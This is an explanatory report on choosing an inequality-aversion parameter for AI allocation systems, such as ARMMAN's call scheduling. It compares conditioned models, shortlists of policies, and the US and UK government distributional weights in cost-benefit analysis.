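where σ(v) is the sorted list of outcomes and L(v) is the list of running totals. At λ = 0 this is the full Lorenz test. At λ = 1 an option drops out only if another is at least as good at every rank and better at one. Michailidis and colleagues prove that raising λ never removes an option from the surviving set.

λ therefore resembles ε in reverse, but only ε sets how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. Policy A has running totals of 2, 11 and 20, and policy B has 5, 11 and 17, so neither rules out the other, even at λ = 0. The same is true of (8, 0) and (3, 4), which Michailidis and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. An option fails the Lorenz test only if another scores at least as well at every ε from zero upwards, so the test settles only cases where people with different values of ε already agree.

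The Lorenz method is still useful for shortening the list of policies. The researchers had a system plan transport lines in Xi'an and Amsterdam for up to ten groups of areas, sorted by house prices. Each group's outcome was the share of its travel demand that the line met. With ten groups in Xi'an, an earlier method that keeps every efficient policy returned more than sixty, while the basic Lorenz method returned fewer than ten. Somebody has to set λ before training because it determines which past runs the network imitates. After training, the decision-maker enters a desired outcome for each group. This may be easier to understand than an exponent, although the network may have no policy that achieves the desired outcome.

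The latest point for an adjustment is while the system is running. Siddique and colleagues start with a policy that somebody has already trained to maximise the total, and leave it unchanged. They train a second, smaller network on records of that policy at work, mixed with some random actions. It estimates Q(a), how much each action a will eventually add to welfare given what everyone has received so far. If the original policy takes action a with probability π(a), the adjusted policy takes it with probability

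$$\pi'(a)\propto\pi(a)\,e^{kQ(a)}$$

where k is the strength of the adjustment and k = 0 restores the original. This k is not an ε. The second network learns one welfare function with fixed weights, and k only controls how hard it pushes. A deployer who wanted a different degree of aversion would have to train that network again, though not the original policy.

The method also does not match the paper's stated goal. The second network's reward at each step is the increase in welfare so far. Adding up these increases and averaging over runs gives expected welfare, whereas the goal is to maximise the welfare of expected outcomes. The two are equal when nothing is random, but not in general.

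On the two-species problem, the adjusted policies protected the weaker species better than any other method, but on two harder problems they left the worst-off objective with almost nothing. The figures below are for PPO, a standard training algorithm.

| Problem | Policy | Total | Worst-off objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four crops | Original | 700 | 0.01 |
| Four crops | Adjusted while running | 804 | 0.03 |
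| Four crops | Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 |
| Three resources | Original | 290 | 0.03 |
| Three resources | Adjusted while running | 296 | 0.22 |
| Three resources | Trained on Gini welfare | 280 | 57 |

The adjustment did lower the coefficient of variation, a common measure of inequality, from 1.00 to 0.88 on the crops problem. Since the worst crop still yielded almost nothing, the improvement must have come from the crops in the middle, and a deployer who watched only that measure would have missed this. The formula can only reweight actions that the original policy sometimes takes, and the value it gives each action assumes that the old behaviour largely resumes afterwards. A single step towards a neglected crop is worth little if the policy then returns to its old behaviour, which is probably why the method worked poorly here. Training on welfare from the start did not always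 solve the problem either, as it also left the worst crop at 0.05 or less with two other algorithms.

### Checking a dial against direct training

Tsoi and Dönmez made the closest check of whether a setting's number matches its effect. They used MODPO, which trains a separate language model for each weighting of two qualities. One quality was always helpfulness, and a higher weight favoured it. They studied seven pairs, and they tested the pair that included answer length in both directions because a developer might want either longer or shorter answers. People had labelled the data for four pairs, and GPT-4 had labelled the other three.

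Before training, they took two measurements for each pair of qualities that took little compute: the conflict rate, which is the share of comparisons in which the two qualities favoured different answers, and the correlation between the two scores on answers from a reference model not yet trained on either preference. They then checked at which weights the trained model beat the reference model on both qualities.

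| Paired with helpfulness | Labels from | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | People | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| Shorter answers | People | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | None |
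| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | None |

The measurements predicted the results fairly well for the human-labelled data. Correctness and helpfulness improved together at every weight, and Tsoi and Dönmez argue that a dial between them would offer a false choice. Helpfulness and brevity did conflict, and the dial between them worked. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average answer grew from 41 words to 275.

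The other three pairs looked compatible beforehand, yet the second quality got worse at every weight. Much of this came from how the models generated text. Some wrote answers averaging more than 900 words, and over 95 per cent of those answers repeated a four-word phrase. The researchers generated the answers again with a penalty on repetition, which cut their length by more than half. On these three pairs, the average scores for helpfulness and the second quality then rose by 0.14 and 0.13, while scores on the other pairs hardly changed. Honesty and instruction-following now scored above the reference model at every weight, honesty by less than 0.02, but truthfulness stayed below it.

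Tsoi and Dönmez treat the cause as uncertain, because the penalty changed the wording and content of the answers as well as their length, and the same reward model scored both versions. The second set may have been better, or the reward model may just give repetitive answers lower scores. They also retrained the second quality's reward model on the conflicting comparisons alone. For instruction-following, this moved the results towards a trade-off without quite producing one, but the smaller data set also differed in other ways.

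A second experiment asked whether a few trained models can stand in for a continuous dial. The qualities were helpfulness and harmlessness, and the targets were weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. One approach was to use the trained model with the nearest weight, from a set of either six or three. The other was to merge the two neighbouring models by averaging their adapters. The researchers compared each substitute with a model trained directly at the target weight. The average gaps, leaving out 0.5 because the smaller set already contained it, were:

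| Substitute | Gap in helpfulness score | Gap in harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 |

The directly trained models' helpfulness scores went from −0.2 at a weight of 0.1 to 4.8 at 0.9, and their harm scores went from 2.5 to 12.0. Merging did best overall, but at 0.9 its helpfulness score differed from the directly trained model's by 2.1 points. Half of its ten comparisons with direct training showed no clear difference.

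The model trained directly at 0.8 scored 5.8 for helpfulness and the one trained directly at 0.9 scored 4.8, although the higher weight should have raised the score. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so nobody can say how much of a gap between the substitute and a directly trained model comes from the substitute and how much from chance variation in training.

### Open questions for an ε dial

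None of these six studies trained a model that takes ε as an input. The natural test would follow Tsoi and Dönmez's second experiment. A developer would train one conditioned model over a range of ε and separate models at fixed values such as 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 10, with several training runs at each value, then compare what each person gets. The total should be highest at ε = 0, and the worst-off person's outcome should be highest at the top of the range. Comparing average welfare scores would not be enough, because the average can rise while the worst-off get nothing.

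The fairness experiments also had only two to ten objectives, while ARMMAN has 200,000 mothers. At a high ε, the score depends almost entirely on the few people who seem to be doing worst. With that many mothers, some will seem to be doing worst because the system has misjudged their records, so training could respond to those errors. Grouping the mothers would reduce the noise, but would hide anyone doing badly in a group that was doing well.

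An ε dial could give misleading results because of how outcomes are measured, much as the weight dial did because of length and repetition. Raising ε might lead SAHELI to favour calls that keep the least engaged mothers listening just past the 30 seconds that count as engagement, whether or not they learn anything. None of the studies had a deployer choose a setting and live with the result.

Finally, the best policy may not change smoothly enough with ε for a continuous dial, as the sudden switch from policy A to policy B near 0.85 suggests. Merging a model trained at 0.8 with one trained at 0.9 might produce a policy that isn't the best at any value of ε. In such cases, offering deployers a few policies that the developer has already tested may be safer.

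## Offering a short list of policies instead of a free choice

A developer can also offer deployers a few finished policies and let them compare how each affects different groups. *Balancing Notions of Equity* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2023) traces this idea to the selection of organ transplantation policies, and Kim and colleagues brought it to reinforcement learning in 2025. Their portfolio must include a good policy for every ε from zero to infinity, so nobody has to agree on a value before seeing the results.

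### The approximation factor

"Good" here means within a factor α of the best. At a given ε, a policy meets the factor α if its score is at least α times the highest score that any available policy achieves. A portfolio meets it if, for every ε, at least one of its policies does. (Some papers use α for inequality aversion. Here it is only ever the approximation factor, a number between 0 and 1.)

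Suppose the only policies available are A, which gives three people (9, 9, 2), and B, which gives them (6, 6, 5). B falls furthest behind A at ε = 0, where it scores 5.67 against A's 6.67, so offering only B guarantees 0.85 of the best available score. A falls furthest behind B under maximin, where it scores 2 against 5, so offering only A guarantees 0.40. Offering both guarantees 1, because the list then includes the best available policy for every ε.

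The power mean grows in proportion to the outcomes, so 0.85 means that, whatever ε someone holds, they should find B at least as good as their favourite policy with everyone's outcome cut by 15 per cent. But the figure doesn't show how the loss differs between people with different values. B is the favourite policy of someone who believes in maximin, while a utilitarian would rate it the full 15 per cent below their own favourite.

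The factor, like the ranking, depends on where the outcome scale starts. If everyone in the example had ten more points under both policies, B alone would guarantee 0.94 and A alone 0.80. A developer would tend to inflate α by counting weeks of listening that would have happened without any calls.

An obvious alternative is to show the Pareto frontier, the set of policies where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Kim and colleagues object that the frontier is usually very large and gives no guidance on choosing from it. In *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location*, Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2025) give the example of splitting one unit between two people, where every split is on the frontier. If the unit is something people want, a portfolio for power means needs only the equal split, which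 is best at every positive ε and ties with every other split at ε = 0.

### How the algorithm builds the list

The algorithm starts near maximin and works down to the utilitarian rule. For N people, its first value is

$$\varepsilon_0=1+\frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

When ε is at least ε₀, the score of any set of outcomes is at most 1/α times what the worst-off person gets. The best policy at ε₀ therefore gets at least α times the highest possible score at every higher value of ε, including maximin. This policy goes on the list first.

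The next step is to find how far down that policy remains good enough. Checking every ε would take forever, but the power mean has a convenient property: for fixed outcomes, the score never falls as ε falls. (A's score, for example, climbs from 2 under maximin to 6.67 at ε = 0.) The best available score must then rise in the same way. Write S(ε) for the policy's score and S*(ε) for the best available score. If the policy passes the test S(a) ≥ αS*(b) for some high value a and lower value b, then for every ε between them

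$$S(\varepsilon)\;\ge\;S(a)\;\ge\;\alpha S^*(b)\;\ge\;\alpha S^*(\varepsilon)$$

One comparison between the two ends therefore covers everything in between.

The algorithm first tries b = 0. If the policy fails the test, a line search repeatedly halves the interval, lowering a when the policy is clearly good enough at the midpoint and raising b when it isn't, until the test succeeds. The algorithm then adds the best policy at that b to the list and restarts the search from there. It stops once the latest policy is good enough all the way to ε = 0.

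With policies A and B and a target of α = 0.8, the first value of ε is about 5.9. B is the better policy there, with a score of 5.54. The best score at ε = 0 is A's 6.67, and 80 per cent of that is 5.33, so B passes and the list has one entry. With a target of 0.9, B would need 6.0 to pass and falls short, and the algorithm ends up listing both policies.

Kim and colleagues prove that the length of the list is at most of the order of

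$$\frac{\ln\kappa}{\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest reward that anyone can receive in a single step. Apart from the last, each step down to a new value raises the best available score by a factor of at least 1/√α, and over the whole range that score cannot rise by more than a factor of κ. The constant in the proof is about 2. If κ is 10, the list could therefore need about 45 policies for α = 0.9 and about 10 for α = 0.6, though the experiments needed far fewer than the bound allows.

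The number of people does not appear in this bound, so a programme with 200,000 mothers need not have a longer list than one with 200. The proof requires every reward to be above zero, but SAHELI gives a reward of 0 for a week in which a mother does not listen, which makes κ infinite if each mother counts separately. Adding up rewards across large groups of mothers avoids the problem, since some mothers in each group will be listening.

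The line search takes a lot of computation because each new value of ε requires another search for the best policy. Kim and colleagues also offer a less demanding heuristic for a developer who can run only a fixed number of searches. It finds the best policy at a high ε and at ε = 0, then repeatedly adds the best policy at the midpoint of the ε interval that seems worst covered. A list of seven policies takes seven searches, but comes with no guarantee.

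### Three experiments

Kim and colleagues tested both methods against lists built from random values of ε and lists of random policies, averaging each over ten draws. They always chose policies from a pool fixed beforehand, so "best" means best in the pool. The tables give the factor each list actually achieved, measured on a grid of ε values. "Searches" is the number of times the main algorithm had to find a best policy.

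The first experiment simulated relief after a natural disaster. An agency divided aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, which differed in income, population density and distance from critical infrastructure. If a cluster got less than it needed, its need could grow. The pool had 10,000 policies, built from six priorities, such as lowest income or highest unmet need, and from weighted and random mixtures of them.

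| Policies on list | Main algorithm | Searches | Heuristic | Random ε | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.706 | 2 | 0.885 | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 9 | 0.921 | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 19 | 0.921 | 0.892 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 43 | 0.921 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 62 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.627 |

For every ε on the grid, a shortlist of five policies included one that matched the best score among all 10,000 to three decimal places. But the score treats each cluster as one person, and the clusters range from 36 residents to 2,782. A policy that looks fair between clusters could be very unfair between residents, and changing ε would not correct that.

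The second experiment used data on 2,100 mothers from the ARMMAN programme and simulated 12 weeks of calls. The pool had 200 policies, each trained on a reward function that a language model had written to favour particular groups. The score again combined results for social groups, not for individual mothers.

| Policies on list | Main algorithm | Searches | Heuristic | Random ε | Random policies |
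|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 2 | 0.938 | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 7 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 15 | 0.938 | 0.929 | 0.589 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 25 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 30 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.635 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 37 | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.647 |
| 7 | 1.000 | 69 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.667 |

The first row is probably the most interesting. A single policy scored at least 92.4 per cent of the best score at every ε, and the heuristic found one that scored at least 93.8 per cent. If ARMMAN adopted the second policy, the loss would be no more than about 6 per cent of the best score, whichever ε someone preferred. A portfolio can therefore show that a dispute about ε matters less than people feared, and a developer might then reasonably fix one policy instead of offering a list.

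These figures may depend on guesses about how mothers respond to calls. In *Balancing Act*, which also drew samples of 2,100 mothers from ARMMAN's January 2022 data, Verma and colleagues had to generate those responses artificially because so few mothers had received a call.

In the third experiment, a taxi on a six-by-six grid serves four routes and can carry one passenger at a time. Some routes are easier than others, so a taxi that maximises its total earnings may neglect the harder ones.

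| Policies on list | Main algorithm | Searches | Heuristic | Random ε | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 17 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 44 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 118 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 144 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The main algorithm's results fall twice as the list gets longer. A fall is possible even when everything works, because the algorithm builds each list afresh for a different target α, and a longer list need not contain the shorter one. The fall at eight policies is more serious because the list achieved 0.87 against a target of 0.9, which the theorem rules out. Kim and colleagues think the likely cause is randomness in the learning algorithm and the difficulty of finding optimal policies. The proof assumes that each search returns the best policy, so the guarantee no longer holds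 if a search returns a slightly worse one. The theorem also requires every reward to be positive, but the taxi's rewards include zeros and a penalty of −10 for picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place.

A developer should therefore publish the factor it measured as well as the target. The measured factor can still be too high, because nobody knows the true best score in a complicated problem, so the comparison has to use the best score the training method found. If the method is bad at finding policies that help the worst-off, a list could score 0.99 and still leave them far below what was possible.

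### Choosing from the list

The main advantage for the person choosing is that the options are concrete. Gupta and colleagues, who apply portfolios to pharmacy siting, want planners to discuss where the pharmacies would go "instead of debating modeling choices". The developer can also test every policy on the list, which it could not do for every setting of a conditioned model.

A complete portfolio does not restrain a deployer who benefits from a low ε, because it must include a policy that is nearly the best at ε = 0. But the algorithm works equally well between any two values, so a developer or regulator could run it over a permitted range, say from 0.5 to 3, and leave out policies that only someone with an ε outside that range would want.

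Kim and colleagues describe the benefit as choosing "without committing to a single fairness principle in advance", but they still commit the chooser to the power mean. Someone who prefers generalised Gini welfare, which puts fixed weights on ranks from worst-off to best-off, may find nothing suitable on the list. Extending the list to cover those rules may not be practical. In a 2023 paper, Gupta and colleagues study the equivalent rules for costs, which put the largest weight on whoever bears the largest cost. They prove that, for some problems, any list that covers all the possible weights must grow almost as fast as a power of the number of people, even if α is poor.

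A more basic problem is that the power mean ignores which person gets which outcome. Suppose a third policy, C, gives the three people (2, 9, 9). It has the same score as A at every ε, so the algorithm doesn't need to list both. But the third person gets 2 under A and 9 under C, and would surely want to know about C. Similarly, two policies could distribute calls with the same degree of inequality, with one giving fewer to older mothers and the other giving fewer to younger mothers. If the list included only one, the deployer would not know that they could choose which group gets fewer calls.

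The developer could reduce this problem by also listing policies that score similarly but leave different people worse off. It would then have to decide which differences between people are worth showing, as it does whenever it charts the results. Kim and colleagues chart three policies from the ARMMAN portfolio, comparing each with a baseline across levels of education and age. The chart does not show income, though the programme records it. Verma and colleagues' review of SAHELI lists other details that mothers give when they enrol, including preferred language, number of children and who owns the phone. A policy could leave out most speakers of one language and still look balanced on the chart.

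In *Balancing Act*, a language model wrote a reward function to favour low-income mothers. The low-income group did better, but highly educated mothers did worse, and a user looking only at income would not have seen the second change. In their work on pharmacies, Gupta and colleagues found that mostly Black areas make up 35 per cent of Mississippi's census block groups but 61 per cent of its medical deserts, which are poor areas far from medical services. Planners can see this disparity because the researchers' online map includes race.

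The method doesn't determine who picks from the list. Kim and colleagues refer to "decision-makers", who in their health example are the organisation's staff. A ministry could use the same list, or the mothers could vote on the outcomes it shows. But whoever chooses is limited to policies that other people selected from a pool they had generated. If none of the 200 candidates did much for mothers who share a phone with their husbands, no choice from the list would either, and α would still be close to 1.

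## Values set by governments: distributional weights in cost-benefit analysis

A public authority could take the choice away from developers and deployers by publishing a value of ε, or a permitted range, that every allocation system must use. A clinic could not then lower ε to raise its average outcome, and two programmes with similar patients would treat them alike. People who disliked the value could object when the authority proposed it, challenge it in court, or vote out the government that chose it.

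Governments have tried setting an inequality-aversion parameter, ε, for cost-benefit analysis, in which officials add up a policy's gains and losses in money. Officials multiply each gain or loss by a distributional weight based on the recipient's income, so that a dollar counts for more when it goes to a poor household. The formula for the weight contains ε, so a government that wants officials to use weights has to tell them what value of ε to use.

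### From ε to a weight

Suppose that a household with income y gets wellbeing of

$$u(y)=\frac{y^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

or ln y when ε = 1. One more dollar then adds y^(−ε) to its wellbeing. Dividing this by what the same dollar would add at the median income gives the weight:

$$w(y)=\left(\frac{y}{y_{\text{med}}}\right)^{-\varepsilon}$$

A dollar for a household on the median income counts as one dollar, and at ε = 1, a dollar for a household on half the median counts as two. The power mean gives the same ratio when income is the outcome and the median household is the point of comparison.

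Because the outcome is income, ε here describes only how quickly money loses value, and a utilitarian would use these weights too.

The formula also works only for small changes. If the median income is $75,000, ε is 1.4, and a household on $25,000 gains another $25,000, the gain would be worth $116,400 at the household's starting weight of 4.66. But the weight falls as the household's income rises, and adding up the gain dollar by dollar gives only about $70,000.

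### The American rule of 2023

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's executive office, tells federal agencies how to do cost-benefit analysis. Its Circular A-4 covers regulations and its Circular A-94 covers other federal programmes. In 2023 OMB revised both and set ε at 1.4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), OMB kept the 1.4 between the April draft and the November final version, and left agencies free to decide whether to use weights. Agencies had to publish conventional estimates either way, and the final version added that they should not treat the weighted estimates as primary if these were less informative.

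With a median household income of $75,000, close to the actual figure at the time, the weight is 4.7 at an income of $25,000 and 1.8 at $50,000. It falls to 0.25 at $200,000, just under 0.10 at $400,000 and under 0.03 at $1 million. A policy that median households pay for therefore passes the test if households on $25,000 gain 22 cents for each dollar spent, while households on $1 million would have to gain about $38.

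The economist Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the draft for OMB, opposed the weights. He argued that they expressed the Biden administration's idea of social welfare rather than society's, and cited President Biden's promise not to raise taxes on households earning less than $400,000. If the administration really thought a dollar was worth a tenth as much to a household near that limit as to a median one, he reasoned, it would tax the richer household much more heavily. This is a fair test of consistency, but governments also limit taxes to preserve incentives and win votes, so tax policy is weak evidence of how much anyone thinks a dollar is worth to different households.

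Other specialists also opposed the weights. All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, the field's professional association, and two recent editors of its journal signed a letter against them. In *Advice on Guidance* (Blomquist, 2025), another reviewer describes cost-benefit analysis as mainly a test of efficiency and says that estimates of who gains and loses can complement it. On this view, officials should report the effects on each income group and let elected politicians decide how much those effects matter.

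Defenders reply that an unweighted analysis also uses weights, because it gives every dollar a weight of 1. If ε is 1.4, a household with an income of $200,000 would pay about $1,840 for the same improvement in wellbeing that a household with an income of $25,000 would pay $100 for. Adding up dollars therefore counts that improvement about 18 times as heavily for the richer household. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, calls this a bias against people with low incomes. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, called it "a clear empirical flaw" that current practice ignores how the value of a dollar falls as income rises. Liscow and Sunstein, in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, defend the weights at length for the spending decisions that Circular A-94 covers.

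The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2023) illustrated what conventional analysis can hide with the first Trump administration's 2019 proposal to restrict eligibility for food assistance. The administration's analysis recorded billions of dollars in lost benefits as a "transfer" from recipients to the government. A transfer does not change the unweighted total, because one side gains what the other loses. At ε = 1.4, however, taking $1 billion from households on $25,000 and giving it to households on the median income would count as a loss of about $3.7 billion.

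Officials cannot avoid weighting people somehow, as defenders of distributional weights argue, but critics can accept this and still prefer unweighted dollars because they think other policies redistribute more cheaply. Suppose a household with an income of $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000 in a flood zone. A weighted analysis would approve spending up to $116,400 of median households' money to save it. Paying the owner $70,000 to accept the loss would leave everyone better off than spending the full amount on flood defences. This objection is strong where somebody can make that payment, but an agency that only writes building rules usually can't, so its only alternative to the defences is to do nothing.

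The value of 1.4 was also hard to defend. OMB cited six kinds of evidence but did not show how it had combined them, and Viscusi complained that no researcher could reproduce the result. According to Acland, a recent meta-analysis suggests a range of 1.2 to 2.0. Both 1.4 and 1.8 would be reasonable choices within that range.

### Lives and incentives

Most of the measured benefits of US regulation come from lower risks of death. Agencies value each death that a rule is expected to prevent at about $12 million, whatever the income of the people at risk. Applying the weights would have raised that value to $56 million for people with incomes of $25,000 and lowered it to $320,000 for people with incomes of $1 million, which OMB would not accept.

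In the final Circular A-4, OMB told agencies not to weight these benefits. Its reasoning was that richer people would pay more to reduce a risk of death, so using one figure for everyone already favours the poor. If the amount people would pay rises in proportion to y^η, then its weighted value is proportional to

$$y^{\,\eta}\times y^{-\varepsilon}=y^{\,\eta-\varepsilon}$$

which is the same for everyone when η = ε. OMB assumed that η was 1.4 as well.

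Most labour-market studies put η below 1, as Viscusi pointed out, and many put it near 0.6. At 0.6 the two effects don't cancel, so applying the weights consistently would still make preventing a death among people on $25,000 worth about 19 times as much as preventing one among people on $1 million. OMB could have said more simply that public policy should count lives equally, which is a moral position that estimates of ε for income can't support or refute.

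*Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss* (Hemel, 2024) identified a problem for anyone who favours weights. Circular A-4 counted the benefits of redistribution but not its main cost. A rule that helps poorer people more than richer people reduces the reward for earning more. Some people then work a little less and pay less tax, and economists call the resulting loss to society deadweight loss.

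Hemel proposes to estimate the tax revenue lost through a rule's effect on incentives with a method from tax economics. Suppose a rule has the same effect on incentives as raising the income tax rate from 30 to 31 per cent. People would keep 69 cents of each extra dollar instead of 70, or 1.4 per cent less. If their taxable income falls by a quarter of that percentage, $100 billion of income shrinks by about $360 million and the government loses about $110 million in tax. Officials would decide who bears that loss and include it in the weighted total.

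This loss does not occur when the benefit depends on something people cannot change by earning less. Hemel's example is a rule on the distance between airline seats. Tall people earn more on average, so a rule that gave them less legroom would redistribute towards the poor, but working less would not change anyone's height.

Omitting deadweight loss also carried a legal risk. US courts can strike down a regulation if the agency failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, and Hemel thought that deadweight loss could qualify. A judge can therefore question a value set by a public authority, which would be difficult to do with a value in a company's training code.

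### How the American rule ended

On 31 January 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), which directs the head of OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in a memorandum that the White House lists under 12 February. Accounts give different dates because the change took these two steps. The news report *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* (E&E News) treated the January order as the end of the 2023 version, while Dudley (2025), in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, dates its rescission to February.

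The 2023 version of Circular A-94, which contained the same weights, remained in force until 8 April, when OMB's director, Russell Vought, revoked it and restored the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Trump also revoked the Biden order that had started the revision of Circular A-4 (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*).

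According to Febrizio and colleagues, the 2023 Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules only from 1 January 2025. It covered proposed rules for less than a year and those final rules for six weeks, and agencies hardly used the weights during that time. Acland, who worked at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024 and took part in the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, knows of relatively few real examples of weighting. There is therefore almost no American evidence on whether weights would have changed decisions.

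The US weights offer better evidence of how long a public value lasts. At a 2023 conference, Viscusi guessed that any Republican or centrist Democratic administration would drop them. OMB took seven months to finalize its draft, with public comments and peer review. Vought's memorandum revoking the weights is one paragraph long and took effect immediately.

This counts for or against public authorities depending on whether one wants accountability or stability from them. Voters chose a president who opposed the rule, and it was withdrawn, which is how an accountable system should work. But opponents had argued from the start that the weights lacked broad support, and anyone planning a system that will run for ten years can't rely much on a value that lasts only while one party governs.

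### Weighting in practice

Even with income data, an analyst must make many choices before applying a weight. In the usual procedure, as Acland describes it, the analyst sorts the affected people into income bands, estimates each band's share of the cost or benefit, multiplies that share by the weight at the middle of the band, and adds up the results.

The weight at the middle of an income band is lower than the band's average weight, because weights rise faster towards the bottom of the band than they fall towards the top. With a median income of $75,000 and ε = 1.4, the weight at the middle of a band from $20,000 to $50,000 is 2.91, but the average weight is 3.25 if incomes are spread evenly across the band. Acland suggests averaging the weights at the two ends, then averaging the result with the weight at the middle. This gives 3.49, which is closer but too high.

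Two other errors favour the poor by overstating the income gap. Official income data usually leave out taxes and benefits, which makes poor households look poorer than they are and rich ones richer. Richer households also tend to have more members, so their income per person is lower than it seems. Acland corrects for both errors and prefers records on individual households where they exist.

He also limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5. Without an upper limit, a few people with almost no income could decide the result, and he worries that this would discredit the method. He admits that the limits are arbitrary, but says that little is known about the value of money outside the range they cover, which includes about 85 per cent of US households. The upper limit affects the poorest households, whom the formula would otherwise help most, so a household on $5,000 counts no more than one on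 $10,000.

### The British rule

The United Kingdom still publishes a value. Government departments must follow the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) when they propose significant public spending, and should use it for regulations. It gives the weight for a group as

$$\left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3}$$

with both incomes adjusted for household size and composition. The value of ε is therefore 1.3, which the Treasury bases on a review of international evidence. Analysts may use the weights but do not have to. If they do, they must show the weighted and unweighted results together.

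Suppose the national median income is £35,000 and a scheme brings £10 million to a group whose median income is £20,000, at a cost of £15 million to people on about the national median. Unweighted, the scheme loses £5 million. The group's weight is 2.07, which raises the benefit to £20.7 million, so the scheme gains £5.7 million. The minister sees both figures. If the group's median income could be from £18,000 to £22,000, the weight could be from 2.37 to 1.83, and the UK government suggests testing how much this uncertainty matters.

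The guidance also asks for switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being worthwhile. It does not specifically ask for a switching value for ε, but this is easy to calculate. The scheme breaks even when 1.75^ε = 1.5, so ε is about 0.72. The minister can then ask whether ε is above or below 0.72, which is much easier to answer than whether it is 1.3 or 1.4.

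The 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book used two values of ε, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value to people as they get richer. It used 1.3 to compare rich and poor people alive at the same time, but 1.0 in the discount rate for future benefits. Future benefits are discounted partly because future generations will probably be richer, so an extra pound should matter less to them. The standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent consisted of expected growth of 2 per cent multiplied by an ε of 1.0, plus 1.5 per cent for other reasons. With an ε of 1.3, the rate would have been 4.1 per cent, and £100 arriving in thirty years would have been worth about £30 instead of £36.

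The choice between the two official values matters moderately for the poor and more for the very rich. The weights below again assume a median of $75,000.

| Household income | ε = 1.0 (UK discounting, 2022) | ε = 1.3 (UK weights) | ε = 1.4 (US weights, 2023) | ε = 2.0 (top of Acland's range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| $50,000 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| $200,000 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
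| $1 million | 0.075 | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.006 |

The British and American values give similar weights, so the two countries disagreed much more about whether to use a value than about what it should be. But the highest value in the published range would nearly double the American weight for a household on $25,000.

British guidance does not apply the 1.3 to everything that people value. The UK government discounts health benefits at only 1.5 per cent, because an extra year of life does not lose value as people get richer. It also puts a single price on a one-point gain in life satisfaction for one person for one year, so a gain from 3 to 4 counts the same as one from 8 to 9. Before any further adjustment, ε is therefore zero for life satisfaction.

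### What carries over to AI systems

The British requirement to show both results would be easy to copy. ARMMAN's engineers could draw up the weekly call list at both ε = 0 and the official value, and managers could see which mothers gained or lost a call. The engineers could also report the switching value, the ε at which the preferred policy changes. This is about 0.85 for the earlier policies A, with outcomes (9, 9, 2), and B, with outcomes (6, 6, 5). A regulator that permitted values from 1 to 2 would not need to choose an exact number, because B ranks higher throughout that range.

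But the two governments use ε to advise a person who then decides. A minister can see that following the weighted result would mean valuing some lives at a fraction of others, and reject it. OMB did much the same when it exempted risks of death. An allocation system applies its ε to every case without that review, so a mistake in ε, or in what it multiplies, directly affects the call list. Somebody would have to check for absurd results before release and regularly afterwards.

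Peer review and public comment would help with this, although governments may not adopt reviewers' recommendations. Viscusi concluded that OMB had made only minor changes after an extensive peer review. That seems a little harsh. OMB did keep the parameter at 1.4, but the exemption for risks of death responded to a fault he had pointed out.

A newly elected government can replace the circular that sets ε in a day, but a developer who has trained ε into a model has to retrain the model to change it. A system that must follow a public value would be safer as a model conditioned on ε or a portfolio covering several values, so that the deployer can switch when the law changes. The developer would have to test the system at values a future government might choose, as well as at the current one.

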